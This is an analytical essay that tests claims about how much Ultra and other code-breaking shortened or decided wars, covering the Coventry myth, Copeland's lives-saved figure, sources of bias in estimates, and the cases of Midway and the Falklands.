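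Keegan argued in his 2003 book on intelligence in war that force decides wars and that willpower in combat counts for more than foreknowledge. Carr (2003) reports in *Only one factor among many* that Keegan took the same view of the Atlantic, where he found intelligence significant but secondary to "the age-old business of fighting it out". Warner replied in *Intelligence in War*, a review for the CIA's journal, that he could think of no working historian of intelligence who believed otherwise. He also objected that Keegan had left out strategic intelligence, the kind that helps national leaders decide policy. That omission is serious here because Hinsley's argument depends on strategic choices such as when to invade France.

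Another reason Keegan's reasoning fits the convoys badly is that convoys did not seek battle. In a passage that the Hoover Institution quotes, he observed that enemies who really seek battle will find each other, and that intelligence then rarely settles the result. But the Admiralty used decrypts mainly to keep convoys and U-boats from meeting, and a ship that arrived because no U-boat saw it owed little to anyone's willpower. His rule works better for Crete or Alamein, but even there it explains only who won. It can't be used to estimate how much later the Allies would have won the war without Ultra.

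### "14 million lives"

Many accounts convert the estimated time saved into lives saved. PBS's *Breaking Enigma*, a television documentary, says some historians think the code-breakers shortened the war by two years and possibly saved 14 million people. The Bill Tutte Memorial's *Bletchley Park* gives estimates of up to two years and 20 million lives.

The figure of 14 million appears to come from Copeland. He published it in June 2012, for the centenary of Turing's birth, in the BBC's *Alan Turing*, and repeated it on Oxford University Press's blog the following month. He took a conservative average of seven million deaths for each year of the war in Europe and multiplied it by two to three extra years:

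7 million × 2 = 14 million

7 million × 3 = 21 million

Copeland presented this as a rough way to convey the scale of Turing's contribution. He added that the war might still have ended in 1945 for some other reason, such as a nuclear weapon dropped on Berlin, but the later versions repeat the number without this warning.

Part of the problem was in Copeland's original argument. He started from the estimate that all of Bletchley's work, "especially" the breaking of U-boat Enigma, had shortened the war by two to four years, but then attributed two to three years to U-boat Enigma alone. Hinsley's estimate also depended on the decrypts about Rommel's supplies and the German army in France. Copeland then credited the effect of breaking U-boat Enigma to Turing himself, which also assumes that none of Turing's colleagues would have broken it without him. If they would have broken it six months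 later, Turing saved only the lives that would have been lost because of the delay, which must be a much smaller number.

Multiplying the extra years by seven million deaths is only valid if those years would have been as deadly as the average year. Seven million a year over the whole war in Europe comes to about 40 million deaths. Most of these were in eastern Europe, where the German and Soviet armies fought and where Germany murdered and starved civilians on a vast scale. An extra year could easily have killed seven million people if both had continued, but would probably have killed far fewer after a Soviet victory or a separate peace in the east. Hinsley said nobody could answer the question of what would have happened there.

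In the atomic bomb example, the same death rate gives 1.75 million extra deaths if the war ends after three months and 21 million if it lasts three more years. The average is about 11.4 million, but again it matches neither ending. If the extra years had been only half as deadly, all three figures would halve. The death toll for the first ending would also have to include the people killed by atomic bombs on German cities.

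Grimsley had the same two years in mind as the documentary, but his estimate of the lives saved was less than a fourteenth of the documentary's figure. He concluded that the three sailors who boarded a sinking U-boat in October 1942 and recovered the documents that led to the breaking of Shark may have saved "hundreds of thousands of lives".

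## Why these claims tend to be too large or too small

Later writers who repeated Copeland's figure of 14 million lives dropped his warning about the atomic bomb. Many such mistakes push estimates in one direction, so they don't cancel out as more people write about Ultra, as random mistakes roughly would. A reader who knows the direction can partly correct for them.

### Before and after 1974

Secrecy made early estimates of Ultra's importance too low. Deutsch points out that even Kahn's long history of codes, published in 1967, described the Enigma machine but listed no British or American success against it. Kahn thought the Soviets had read some Enigma messages by 1942, and he believed "Ultra" was another name for the American solution of Japanese ciphers.

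Other causes received the credit instead. Günter Hessler, a former U-boat commander who wrote a history of the U-boat war for the Admiralty after 1945, ranked radar first among the reasons for Germany's defeat at sea. Radar mattered a great deal, but Hessler had no reason to consider decrypts because German investigators had repeatedly concluded that Enigma was secure.

The historian John P. Campbell notes that service records released in 1972 referred to "Boniface" and "Most Secret Source". Both were names for Ultra, but readers could not make sense of them until Winterbotham's book came out two years later.

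Winterbotham's book then did the most to start the exaggeration of Ultra's importance. Louis Tordella, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, called it "a prolific source of misinformation" in *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham*, a review that the CIA originally classified as secret. Tordella pointed out that the Japanese navy never used Enigma, though Winterbotham thought it had, and said he had never heard of an Enigma message from Hitler. Winterbotham also described a single decrypting device, when Britain alone had almost 200 by 1944. He hardly mentioned naval Enigma, which provides much of the best evidence that Ultra was important.

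More sensational books by Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson soon followed. Stevenson's hero was William Stephenson, who had run British intelligence in the Americas. Deutsch reports that the book made him the supposed discoverer of Ultra. Deutsch also saw a benefit in the errors, which annoyed veterans so much that they came forward with better accounts.

The publication date is therefore worth checking first. If an Ultra success appears in books from the mid-1970s but not in those historians wrote after the records opened, it probably did not happen as described.

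### The bombing of Coventry

The most famous example is the raid on Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940, when about 300 German bombers attacked the city and killed 507 people. Winterbotham claimed that a decrypt naming the city arrived at three that afternoon, and that he telephoned the news to Downing Street. His claim grew into the story that Churchill let Coventry be bombed to protect the secret of Enigma.

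*Myth* (McIver, 2002) shows that the early versions contradict each other. Cave Brown wrote that Churchill knew two days ahead rather than a few hours. In Stevenson's version, Stephenson advised Churchill to sacrifice the city.

Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, used Air Ministry papers and a private secretary's diary to reconstruct what Churchill knew. Decrypts had revealed plans for a very large raid called Moonlight Sonata, but intelligence officers expected it to hit London or the south-east. Churchill was leaving for the country that afternoon when he read the latest report. He turned back because he didn't want to be away while London was under attack, then waited on the Air Ministry roof for bombers that never came. R. V. Jones, an Air Ministry scientist who received the same decrypts as Winterbotham, was sure there had been no message at three o'clock. According to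 The Week's *History detective*, code-breakers failed that day to break Brown, the key the Germans used for the bombers' radio beams.

The British had some clues. A wartime note in The National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water”* records that a German prisoner had told his room-mate that Coventry and Birmingham would be the targets. McIver adds that a decrypt of 12 November pointed to a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham, but it did not mention Moonlight Sonata, and nobody connected the two. Gilbert's statement that the decrypts gave no clue to the destination is therefore a little too strong, unless he meant only those about Moonlight Sonata.

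Another clue seems obvious only in hindsight. The Moonlight Sonata message contained the word "Korn", German for corn, which Jones took to describe the look of a jammed radar screen. A later decrypt used it as the name of a city, apparently Coventry. But the website Ghost Bombers quotes signals from German aircraft over Southampton on 30 November reporting large fires at "Korn", so its meaning is unclear even with the later messages.

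The claim that Churchill sacrificed Coventry also requires that he held back a defence that could have saved it. The Air Staff ordered its countermeasures at three in the morning on 14 November, before anyone knew the target. British fighters flew 123 sorties that night, but according to an official despatch in The Gazette, none of their combats was conclusive. The RAF did not yet have a proper system for fighting at night (postscript to Richards, 2008). An earlier warning might have brought more fire engines to the city, but it would hardly have stopped the bombers.

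The story therefore exaggerates Ultra's importance twice, by relying on an invented message and by treating that message as enough to save a city. To check a story like this, a historian should look for the decrypt, find out when it arrived, and work out what its recipients could have done in the time left.

Gilbert, McIver and Richards all wrote for a magazine published by Churchill's admirers, who had an obvious interest in clearing him. But they cited files that anyone can consult, whereas Winterbotham relied on his memory. John Martin, the private secretary who travelled with Churchill that afternoon, described the journey in *The Times* in 1976, but a playwright still revived the story in 2008.

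### Praise from Churchill and Eisenhower

Churchill's supposed remark that the Allies won the war thanks to Ultra is poorly sourced. Deutsch took it from a 1973 book by Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer who had worked with the Polish code-breakers. Bertrand wrote that Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, had told him Churchill made the remark when presenting Menzies to King George VI. The quotation depends on Bertrand's memory of what was remembered by Menzies, who was the man being complimented. Churchill and Menzies had both died by the time the book came out, so neither could correct it.

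The wording has also changed. In Bertrand's version, Churchill gave the credit to General Menzies's secret weapon. Cave Brown cited the same page in a 1987 biography of Menzies but replaced the secret weapon with "Ultra", and later writers in English copied him. Churchill may well have said something like this, but a compliment made during an introduction to the King is poor evidence of what he thought after weighing all the causes of victory.

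Another popular quotation has no known source. Schilling (2021), in *Winston Churchill said that Alan Turing made the single biggest contribution*, traced it back to the mid-1980s but found no document, date or occasion for it.

The evidence for Eisenhower's praise is much better, because his letter to Menzies of 12 July 1945 survives. In it he called the intelligence from Bletchley priceless and thanked the staff for "their very decisive contribution to the Allied war effort". Winterbotham quoted this verdict in 1974. According to an extract on the website Dayton Codebreakers, Kahn quoted another part in 1976 from a copy in Eisenhower's presidential library.

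Forty years later, Bletchley Park put the letter on display. Publicity on the Eisenhower Foundation's website (2025) said that nobody outside the secret services had seen the document before. This may have been true of the signed original, but the text had been public for decades. Kahn had quoted Eisenhower as writing that the intelligence saved "thousands" of British and American lives, whereas the publicity and the BBC's *Historic Eisenhower letter praising code breakers goes on display* both have the stronger "countless".

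Eisenhower's letter is genuine, but he wrote it to thank people who had helped him, so he had little reason to discuss what could have replaced their work. He also wrote that the intelligence had contributed to the speed of the German defeat. That supports the claim that without Ultra the Allies would have won later, but not that they would have lost.

### Witnesses with something to gain

The letter had hung in the office of the chief of the Secret Intelligence Service. When it went on display, John Scarlett, a former chief of that service, chaired the trust that runs the museum. Nothing about this is improper, but stories of past success help a museum attract visitors and an intelligence agency attract money and recruits.

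Ferris made a similar point about GCHQ, the agency that grew out of Bletchley. According to the BBC, he wrote that a "cult of Bletchley" had protected GCHQ and boosted its reputation. In a foreword to his book, Jeremy Fleming, then GCHQ's director, wrote that the agency had a "globally recognised brand" and that it owed this to its predecessors.

GCHQ commissioned Ferris's history and limited what he could see and publish. He argued that his freedom to question the cult of Bletchley showed that the agency had sincerely let him reach his own conclusions. That freedom is some evidence of his independence, but only about Bletchley. In the same interview, he said GCHQ was probably Britain's most important strategic asset, and he claimed far more for its work in the Falklands than for its work against Germany.

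Self-interest can also make estimates too small. Generals have reason to play down decrypts, because crediting them makes a victory seem less the result of the general's skill. Deutsch writes that Bernard Montgomery, the British commander at Alamein, resented even Churchill knowing how much Ultra had helped him. The defeated side has reason to exaggerate the role of decrypts. According to Deutsch, Ultra was kept secret after 1945 partly for fear that the Axis countries would use it as an excuse for losing.

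Testimony is more convincing when it goes against the witness's interest. Tordella spent his career in code-breaking, yet he wrote that it "did not win the war". Hinsley, in his 1992 lecture published by King's College London, gave intelligence from simpler tactical codes more credit than Ultra for the defeat of the Italian army in North Africa in February 1941. Arthur Bonsall, a Bletchley veteran who later ran GCHQ, wrote in *Bletchley Park and the RAF Y Service* that Enigma did not give air commanders the constant supply of current information they needed. All three still thought highly of code-breaking, so their reservations deserve more weight than further praise would.

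### The messages that people remember

People tell stories about the decrypts that affected events. Far fewer remember the roughly 1,000 messages the Allies decrypted during the Norwegian campaign of 1940, or the 5,000 from the German attack on France and the Low Countries. Deutsch thought neither batch had much effect. The Allies lost in Norway even though the decrypts revealed all the essentials of how the Germans had arranged their forces.

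A list of successes also leaves out the times when Ultra did harm. In early 1941 the British knew from decrypts that Rommel had orders not to attack before May. The decrypts were accurate, but Rommel ignored his orders and attacked in March, winning his first victory in Africa. Deutsch also blamed the surprise in the Ardennes partly on Ultra. The Germans had kept radio silence about the offensive, and Allied staffs relied so heavily on decrypts that they neglected other adequate signs of it. Hinsley thought the decrypts did contain a useful warning, and that closer attention to them might have prevented the surprise. If Deutsch was right, the Ardennes was another case in which Ultra did harm.

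Writers who leave out the enemy's code-breakers, such as the German navy's B-Dienst, may also overstate the Allied advantage by counting every convoy that Allied decrypts saved but none that German decrypts endangered.

Selection can also make Ultra look less useful than it was. When the Admiralty steered a convoy around a patrol line, the voyage was usually uneventful and the crews didn't know why, which makes a less dramatic story than a sunk U-boat. Because Ultra probably did more to save ships than to sink U-boats, a collection of dramatic incidents could overstate the value of a typical decrypt and still understate Ultra's value to the whole campaign.

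Historians can avoid all these problems by choosing cases before knowing how they ended. They could take every decrypt from twenty randomly chosen days, or every convoy that sailed in a given month, and record what happened to each. Behrens and Oehlen worked roughly this way, which is one reason their estimates are more useful than anecdotes.

### How imagination and theory shape estimates

Experts can also be wrong when they have no stake in the answer. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts how likely it had been, at successive dates in October 1962, that the Cuban missile crisis would end more violently than it did.

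They also had experts divide the violent endings into smaller groups. The fighting might have stayed in the Caribbean or spread beyond it, and in either case it might have killed fewer than 100 people, more with conventional weapons, or more with nuclear weapons. These six endings together include every "more violent ending", so their probabilities should add up to the probability of that broader category. The six estimates added up to much more, and adding the estimate for a peaceful ending took the total well above 100 per cent.

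Suppose an expert puts the chance that a crisis will end violently at 30 per cent. When asked separately about the six violent endings, he can easily picture each one and gives each a 10 per cent chance. His total is now 60 per cent, though he has learned nothing new about the crisis.

The same thing can happen to someone who imagines a war without Ultra. The more fully a writer describes Rommel in Cairo, British ports starved of supplies and a failed landing in France, the more likely a long delay may seem. A simple precaution is to estimate the overall chance of a long delay first, then divide all the possibilities into separate branches whose probabilities add up to 100 per cent. The dull branches, such as one in which the Admiralty finds more escorts and the invasion happens three months late, need as much detail as the exciting ones.

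Experts' existing theories tended to push them the other way, as they had in Tetlock's 1998 study of near misses. Those who trusted general laws of politics and preferred tidy explanations were more likely to reject the alternatives. For example, an expert who believes nuclear deterrence is very reliable will tend to think there was less danger of nuclear war in 1962.

Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that more flexible thinkers, who usually made better forecasts, were also more easily carried away by detailed scenarios. A reader using an expert's estimate should therefore find out what that expert believed about wars in general before looking at the case.

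### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know an outcome, that it was more predictable than it really was. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. He gave people a short description of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some were also told how the war had supposedly ended:

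| What readers were told | Average chance of a British victory | Average chance of a Gurkha victory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the outcome | 34% | 21% |
| The British won | 57% | 14% |
| The Gurkhas won | 30% | 38% |

Readers who knew an outcome found reasons for it in the same description that had left others unsure.

Hindsight can distort judgments of Ultra in both directions. Because we know that the Allies won, victory looks more certain than it did in 1942, and any single cause of it looks less important. But we also know that the Germans bombed Coventry, so a word like "Korn" looks like a clear warning. This makes the intelligence seem better than it was, and the people who received it seem more foolish or more sinister.

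Forecasts from the time help correct for hindsight, because the forecasters could not know the result. If the Admiralty's planners expected heavy losses in a particular month, a historian should hesitate to call the convoys safe. Historians could also change the names in a file of intelligence reports, give it to colleagues who don't know the case, and ask them what they expect to happen next.

### Would superior industry have won anyway?

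People who are tired of exaggerated claims about Ultra often make the opposite mistake. They argue that the Allies would have won whatever happened at Bletchley, because the United States, the Soviet Union and the British Empire had far more men, factories and oil than Germany. Kahn made a careful version of this argument, adding that Ultra became useful only when the Allies had the power to exploit it.

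This may well be right as a claim about who would have won. Other factors could still have mattered, because superior production takes time to have an effect and the enemy goes on killing people in the meantime.

Suppose the Allies have 6 million tons of shipping available for an invasion, need 12 million, and build 1 million a month. With decrypts, they lose 400,000 tons a month, so they gain 600,000 and are ready in 10 months. Without decrypts, they lose 600,000 tons a month, so they gain 400,000 and are ready in 15 months. They have the same industrial superiority and succeed in both cases, but without decrypts they are ready five months later and lose 9 million tons of ships instead of 4 million.

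Now suppose they can build only 500,000 tons a month. With decrypts, they still gain 100,000 tons a month and will be ready after five years, but without decrypts they lose ships faster than they build them and are never ready. The value of intelligence therefore depends on how much of a country's industrial potential has already become ships, aircraft and trained crews. American ship production in 1943 is weak evidence of whether Britain could have done without the U-boat decrypts in 1941.

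In his answer to Kahn, Deutsch accepted that Bletchley's best period coincided with growing Allied strength, but he thought Ultra had done most to speed up victory between the summers of 1940 and 1943, when the two sides were more evenly matched. His argument is weak for the Battle of Britain, because Hinsley later found no substance in the claims about Ultra's role there. It is much stronger for the Atlantic in 1941 and Egypt in 1942.

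Another problem with the argument from industry is that Allied strength depended partly on the campaigns in which Ultra helped. American tanks were no use in Europe until ships had carried them across the Atlantic, and Ultra helped protect those ships. The claim that superior resources made Ultra unimportant would also imply, implausibly, that radar, convoys and good generals were unimportant, since the Allies could presumably have won eventually without any one of them.

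Anyone who argues that superior production would have won the war anyway should estimate when it would have done so without the source, and how many more ships and lives would have been lost because of the delay. The source was marginal if victory would have come three months later with a few dozen more ships lost, but very important if the delay would have been two years, even though the result was never in doubt.

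### Warning signs

When a text calls a technology or an intelligence source decisive, these are reasons to be suspicious:

- The writer never explains what would have happened without it, or by what date.
- A famous person's praise has no date, or comes from someone whom it flatters.
- The text quotes a secret message but not when it arrived or what anyone could have done about it.
- Every example is a success, and only one side seems to have had code-breakers.
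- A cautious range has turned into its highest figure.
- The disaster that supposedly would have followed takes up several pages, while substitutes get a sentence.
- The main witnesses worked on the project, or the publisher benefits from its reputation.

A text that dismisses the source is also suspect if its author wrote before the records opened, or argues that the stronger side would have won anyway but doesn't ask how much longer that would have taken.

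## The whole test applied to Midway and the Falklands

The eight steps grew out of the argument about Ultra, so they need testing on other claims. In June 1942, American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers near Midway, an atoll in the central Pacific, after code-breakers warned of the attack. In 1982, Britain retook the Falkland Islands from Argentina while reading Argentine naval messages. People have credited both victories to intelligence.

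### Midway, June 1942

The usual claim is that without reading JN-25, the Japanese navy's main operational code, the United States would have lost the Battle of Midway or never fought it. These outcomes are very different, because the Americans could have lost three carriers in a defeat but would have lost only the atoll if they had missed the battle. A testable version that covers both is that, without the decrypts, the Americans would probably not have sunk the four Japanese carriers in June 1942.

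Japanese clerks used a codebook to turn words into numbers, then disguised the numbers with a cipher that changed from time to time. *A Priceless Advantage* (Parker, 2017) quotes a message of 26 May in which Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, reported that his code-breakers were copying only 60 per cent of the messages they could have, and decoding 40 per cent of those. They were therefore reading about a quarter of the available messages (0.6 × 0.4 = 24 per cent).

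In these messages the Japanese called their target AF. Code-breakers in the Philippines identified AF as Midway in March, and those in Hawaii and Melbourne agreed, but some analysts in Washington thought it might be Samoa, Hawaii or the American west coast. NSA's *Water Shortage* (2021) describes how Joseph Rochefort, head of the code-breaking unit at Pearl Harbor, settled the question. At his unit's suggestion, the garrison on Midway radioed in plain English that it was having trouble with its water supply. On 22 May, Melbourne published a decrypt in which the Japanese reported that AF had only enough water for two weeks.

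NSA adds that Nimitz could not commit his limited forces on a hunch, but the dates in Parker's account suggest that he had already committed them. On 16 May he told Washington that he expected the main Japanese striking force at Midway, and ordered the carriers *Enterprise* and *Hornet* back from the South Pacific. Two days later he told them and the damaged *Yorktown* to hurry. Parker also knows of no direct evidence that the ruse happened as people tell it, although the decrypt exists. The message ended the argument in Washington, but Nimitz would probably have sent the same ships to Midway without it.

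#### The world without the decrypts

Removing the JN-25 decrypts from March onwards would change too much, because they had also led the American carriers to the Coral Sea in early May. The Americans lost the *Lexington* there, but the battle kept two Japanese carriers out of the Midway operation. Without it, Japan might have brought six carriers to Midway instead of four.

A better starting point is the cipher change that the Japanese made on 27 May, which immediately made almost all new JN-25 messages unreadable. Suppose they had made it on 8 May, as the Coral Sea battle ended, and the Americans had needed at least a month to break the new cipher. Nimitz would still have known that AF probably meant Midway and that a carrier force was assembling. But he would not have had the later messages that revealed the direction of the attack, most of the ships taking part, and the day, which code-breakers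 learned after solving a separate date cipher on 25 May.

Without the decrypts, Nimitz might well have kept his carriers in the south. Even with them, naval planners in Washington on 15 May expected the Japanese to attack north-eastern Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji. With less evidence, more people would presumably have agreed with the planners. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, thought that without code-breaking the American forces would have been "3,000 miles out of place", according to NSA. He may have exaggerated a little, since on 12 May Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, was already urging Nimitz to pull *Enterprise* and *Hornet* back because they were within range of Japanese aircraft. But Nimitz could have pulled them back without sending them to Midway.

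#### What could have replaced the decrypts

In a situation estimate in late May, Nimitz called communications intelligence his "sole source of information". This included traffic analysis and direction finding, which did not depend on reading JN-25. The real cipher change shows how well these two methods worked without codebreaking. After 27 May, analysts in Hawaii could still tell which Japanese units Tokyo was addressing, and direction finders located a line of weather ships. But the carriers kept almost complete radio silence, and nobody located them by radio before the battle. The analysts also missed a battleship force that was about 700 miles west of Midway and approaching.

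Patrol aircraft were a better substitute, but they gave warning late. They found the invasion force about 700 miles from Midway on 3 June and the carriers just after dawn on 4 June. At 20 knots, ships 3,000 miles away would have needed about six days to reach Midway, and even ships at Pearl Harbor would have needed more than two. Nimitz had also reinforced Midway because of the decrypts, so without them the atoll would have had fewer aircraft to search with.

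The Japanese attack on the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, at the same time as Midway is a rough comparison. Nimitz sent the local commander, Robert Theobald, the same kind of intelligence about Japanese plans. Theobald suspected a deception and stationed his main force 400 miles south of Kodiak, far from Attu and Kiska, which the Japanese then occupied. He had no carriers, so he might have failed to stop them anyway. Still, his choice is some evidence of where a sensible admiral might put his ships without decrypts he trusted.

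#### Where luck took over

Japan sent more than 200 ships and submarines to Midway and the Aleutians, but most were too far away to help its carriers. The two sides were fairly even where they met, by Parker's count:

| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 4 | 3 |
| Escorts | 17 | 22 |
| Carrier aircraft | 229 | 234 |
| Other aircraft | 17 seaplanes | 110 on Midway |

The decrypts gave Nimitz this near-equality and the chance to attack first. Attacking first was valuable because, according to War on the Rocks' *The Battle of Midway*, the side that first found and attacked the enemy carrier generally won in American exercises between the wars.

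The decrypts did not lead aircraft to the Japanese carriers. One suggested that the Japanese would launch their aircraft 50 miles north-west of Midway, but a patrol plane met the attack 150 miles out. Nimitz had also made his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, estimate where and when the carriers would appear. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* credits that estimate partly to Layton's years of studying Japanese in Japan. He would still have had that knowledge if the Japanese had changed their cipher.

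Much went wrong after the American aircraft took off. The commander of *Hornet*'s air group led most of it too far west to find the enemy, and all ten of its fighters ran out of fuel and came down in the sea, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-4*. Torpedo squadrons from the three carriers attacked separately, and only six of their 41 aircraft survived. Wade McClusky, leading 33 dive-bombers from *Enterprise*, also missed the Japanese at first, but then reached their carriers at the same time as 17 dive-bombers from *Yorktown*. Together the two groups wrecked three carriers. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 006* attributes this result to both chance and McClusky's good judgement. The Americans later sank the fourth carrier, but lost *Yorktown*.

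The Japanese had bad luck with their own intelligence. Their radio analysts noticed that 72 of 180 messages from Pearl Harbor were urgent, and suspected from this that an American force was at sea. Isoroku Yamamoto, the Japanese commander, did not pass this warning to his carriers, perhaps because he did not want to break radio silence.

So much luck might seem to weaken the case for the code-breakers, but it mainly weakens the claim that the decrypts were enough to win. Suppose that the Americans had an even chance of sinking the four carriers with the decrypts and a one-in-ten chance without them, and that the decrypts could only help. Given that they did sink them, the probability that they needed the decrypts is:

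1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8, or 80 per cent

The 10 per cent is a guess, but a much higher figure is hard to defend. It would require the American carriers to have been near Midway for some other reason, and nobody has suggested a good one. The claim about the battle is stronger than almost any similar claim about Ultra.

#### The Pacific war

A U.S. Department of Defense brochure goes further, suggesting that a miscalculation by Nimitz could have been fatal to the Allied war effort in the Pacific. American shipbuilding makes this unlikely. By December 1943, seven large Essex-class carriers and nine light carriers had joined the American fleet, according to *The Japanese Carrier Force in WWII (1941-1945)* (2019), while Japan had added only two converted light carriers that year.

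If the Americans had lost all three of their carriers at Midway and sunk none, they would still have had *Saratoga* and *Wasp*. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-005-2* records that *Saratoga* was out of action until June and *Wasp* was in the Atlantic until July. If neither side had lost any more, the United States would have had nine large carriers by the end of 1943, and Japan would have had six, counting the four from Midway and the two that missed the battle. If the American carriers had stayed away from Midway, the United States would have had twelve to Japan's six.

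These totals leave out the first fifteen months or so after such a defeat, when Japan would have had the stronger carrier force. It planned to cut Australia off from the United States by taking New Caledonia, Fiji and Samoa, and it might have done so. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, historians of the battle whom Remembered Sky's *1942* discusses, also point out that besides four carriers, Japan lost an organisation that had learned to operate carriers together, which a count of ships does not measure.

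Even with the atomic bomb, defeat at Midway might still have delayed the Allied victory. The aircraft that dropped the bomb flew from the Mariana Islands, which American forces captured in the summer of 1944. If defeat at Midway had postponed that campaign by more than a year, the bombers would have needed another base in August 1945. A later Allied victory with greater losses is therefore a reasonable estimate, but nobody can say with any confidence how much later.

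### The Falklands, 1982

Argentina invaded the Falklands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. Britain sent a fleet with two aircraft carriers and landed troops in May. The Argentine forces on the islands surrendered on 14 June.

John Ferris, who denies that Bletchley Park won the Second World War, told the BBC that he did not think Britain could have won the Falklands War without GCHQ. His main reason was that GCHQ broke Argentine messages so quickly that British commanders knew their opponents' orders within hours. They understood Argentine plans and deployments, which helped both at sea and in retaking the islands. In *Behind the Enigma*, Ferris (2021) worded the claim slightly differently, writing that Britain could not have won without success in signals intelligence.

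Britain had help reading Argentine messages during the Falklands War. Argentina's navy and diplomats used cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the American and West German intelligence services secretly owned and whose machines they had weakened. Jacobs (2020), in *Maximator*, reports that GCHQ could not read these machines' messages when the war began. A Dutch specialist travelled to Britain and explained how the machines worked, but GCHQ still had to solve the messages itself. This account comes from one Dutch source who was directly involved.

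The American NSA could also break almost all Argentine codes, according to *The Role of Cryptology in the Falklands War*. The NSA gave Britain access to its satellite interception but was reluctant to share its code-breaking methods. If GCHQ had failed, the Americans might have passed on finished decrypts instead. Britain would therefore have had a better chance of winning without GCHQ than without any signals intelligence.

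#### The world without the decrypts

Argentina could plausibly have cut off the decrypts itself. On 3 April the British MP Ted Rowlands revealed in the House of Commons that Britain had been reading Argentine messages. Argentina could not replace its machines quickly, but at some stage it began changing their keys every hour instead of every three days. An hour's messages might not contain enough text for code-breakers to work with. The change slowed GCHQ down, but in the imagined war it stops GCHQ and its allies from reading any enciphered Argentine message after 3 April. Britain can still use direction finding and listen to unenciphered radio. The claim is then that Argentina would still have held Stanley, the islands' capital, at the end of June.

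#### What Britain read

A history by a member of GCHQ reproduces many of the intercepts. The most important was the Argentine navy's plan, issued on 24 April, for a co-ordinated attack on the British fleet from several directions. The Royal Navy had the plan by the next day. On 1 May, Britain learned that the Argentines had ordered the attack to begin.

Other intelligence came too late or did not reach the people who needed it. GCHQ had decrypted a message of 28 March that pointed to an invasion, and officials showed it to the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, on the evening of 31 March. The Falklands were 6,800 miles away, so no British force could arrive before the landing on 2 April. In late April the submarine HMS *Conqueror* was looking for Argentine vessels off South Georgia, another British island, but received none of the intelligence about the Argentine submarine *Santa Fe*, which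 was in the area.

A delay of hours was acceptable for planning fleet operations, but it made GCHQ's formal reports too slow for tactical decisions on land. Small teams on two assault ships therefore listened to Argentine radio locally and reported almost at once. Some of that work did not depend on breaking ciphers, so Britain would still have had it in the imagined war without codebreaking.

Late in the campaign, the intercepts revealed how badly the Argentines thought they were doing. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* lists one from 13 June indicating that they could resist for only another 24 to 48 hours. This must have encouraged the British, but the garrison surrendered the next day, so the intercept can hardly have changed the result.

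#### The other sources

Britain had few other ways to find ships in the open ocean. On 1 May, Sandy Woodward, who commanded the British carrier group, planned to send Sea Harrier jets up to 250 miles to look for the Argentine carrier, *Veinticinco de Mayo*. He still had no idea where it was. Two submarines were also hunting for it. Their crews knew from intelligence roughly where the carrier's group was, but they failed to find it.

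British helicopters disabled *Santa Fe* on 25 April, and a search of the submarine produced codebooks and a list of Argentine forces and their locations on the islands. Signals intelligence had helped to locate the submarine, so these documents were not an independent source. Without signals intelligence, Britain might have had neither the decrypts nor the codebooks.

Woodward later said that intelligence had been worth two nuclear submarines and six frigates. This is close to the kind of answer Fogel wanted, because it estimates what Britain would have needed to replace the intelligence. Britain had three nuclear submarines around the islands at the start of May, so by his estimate losing the intelligence would have been a severe setback. But he was valuing all intelligence, not only decrypts, and a loss equal to eight vessels would not necessarily have meant defeat.

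#### The *Belgrano* and the wind

The decrypts had their clearest effect on the Argentine navy. Because of the battle plan, the British ordered *Conqueror* to find and follow a group of ships led by the cruiser *General Belgrano*. Intelligence gave the submarine an area to search, and on 30 April its sonar picked up the noise of the group's tanker from about 57 miles away. On 2 May, Woodward feared that the cruiser was one arm of the planned attack and asked for permission to sink it outside the zone Britain had declared around the islands. The government agreed. *Conqueror* sank *Belgrano* that evening, killing 323 Argentine sailors, and the Argentine fleet stayed in coastal waters for the rest of the war.

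By then the Argentine commander had postponed the attack and turned his ships west. According to GCHQ's account, this intelligence reached the Royal Navy only after the sinking. Critics dispute this, and the Belgrano Inquiry's *GCHQ & US SUPPORT* cites 1985 British newspaper reports that the intercepted orders had gone straight to naval headquarters and to Thatcher's country house. If the critics are right, GCHQ worked faster than its account indicates, which makes the sinking harder to justify but strengthens Ferris's point about speed.

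Without the decrypts, Britain would probably still have placed submarines between Argentina and the islands, and one of them might have sunk a large ship with the same effect. But the submarines would have had a much bigger area to search, and the government would have had less reason to approve an attack outside the exclusion zone.

Calm weather, not decrypts, stopped the Argentine air attack planned for 2 May. The carrier *Veinticinco de Mayo* had six serviceable Skyhawk bombers. The Argentines expected four of them to get through with 16 bombs and score at least four hits on the British carriers. But the ship needed a wind of 15 knots to launch a Skyhawk with two bombs and enough fuel to reach a target 200 miles away. The air that morning was so unusually calm that each aircraft could have carried only one bomb for 80 miles, and the British had moved out of range.

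According to GCHQ's account, losing either carrier would have forced Britain to abandon the whole operation. The margin was therefore narrow, and on 2 May Britain owed its safety largely to the weather. Even with good intelligence the fleet was far from safe, since Argentine forces sank six British ships and a landing craft during the war (MercoPress, 2020).

#### Could Britain have won without it?

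The evidence supports a smaller claim than Ferris's. Suppose Britain had an 80 per cent chance of winning with the decrypts and a 50 per cent chance without them. That would be a very large effect for any source of intelligence, yet the probability that Britain needed the decrypts, given that it won, would be only 1 − 0.5/0.8, or about 38 per cent. Britain "could not have won" without the decrypts only if its chance without them was close to zero.

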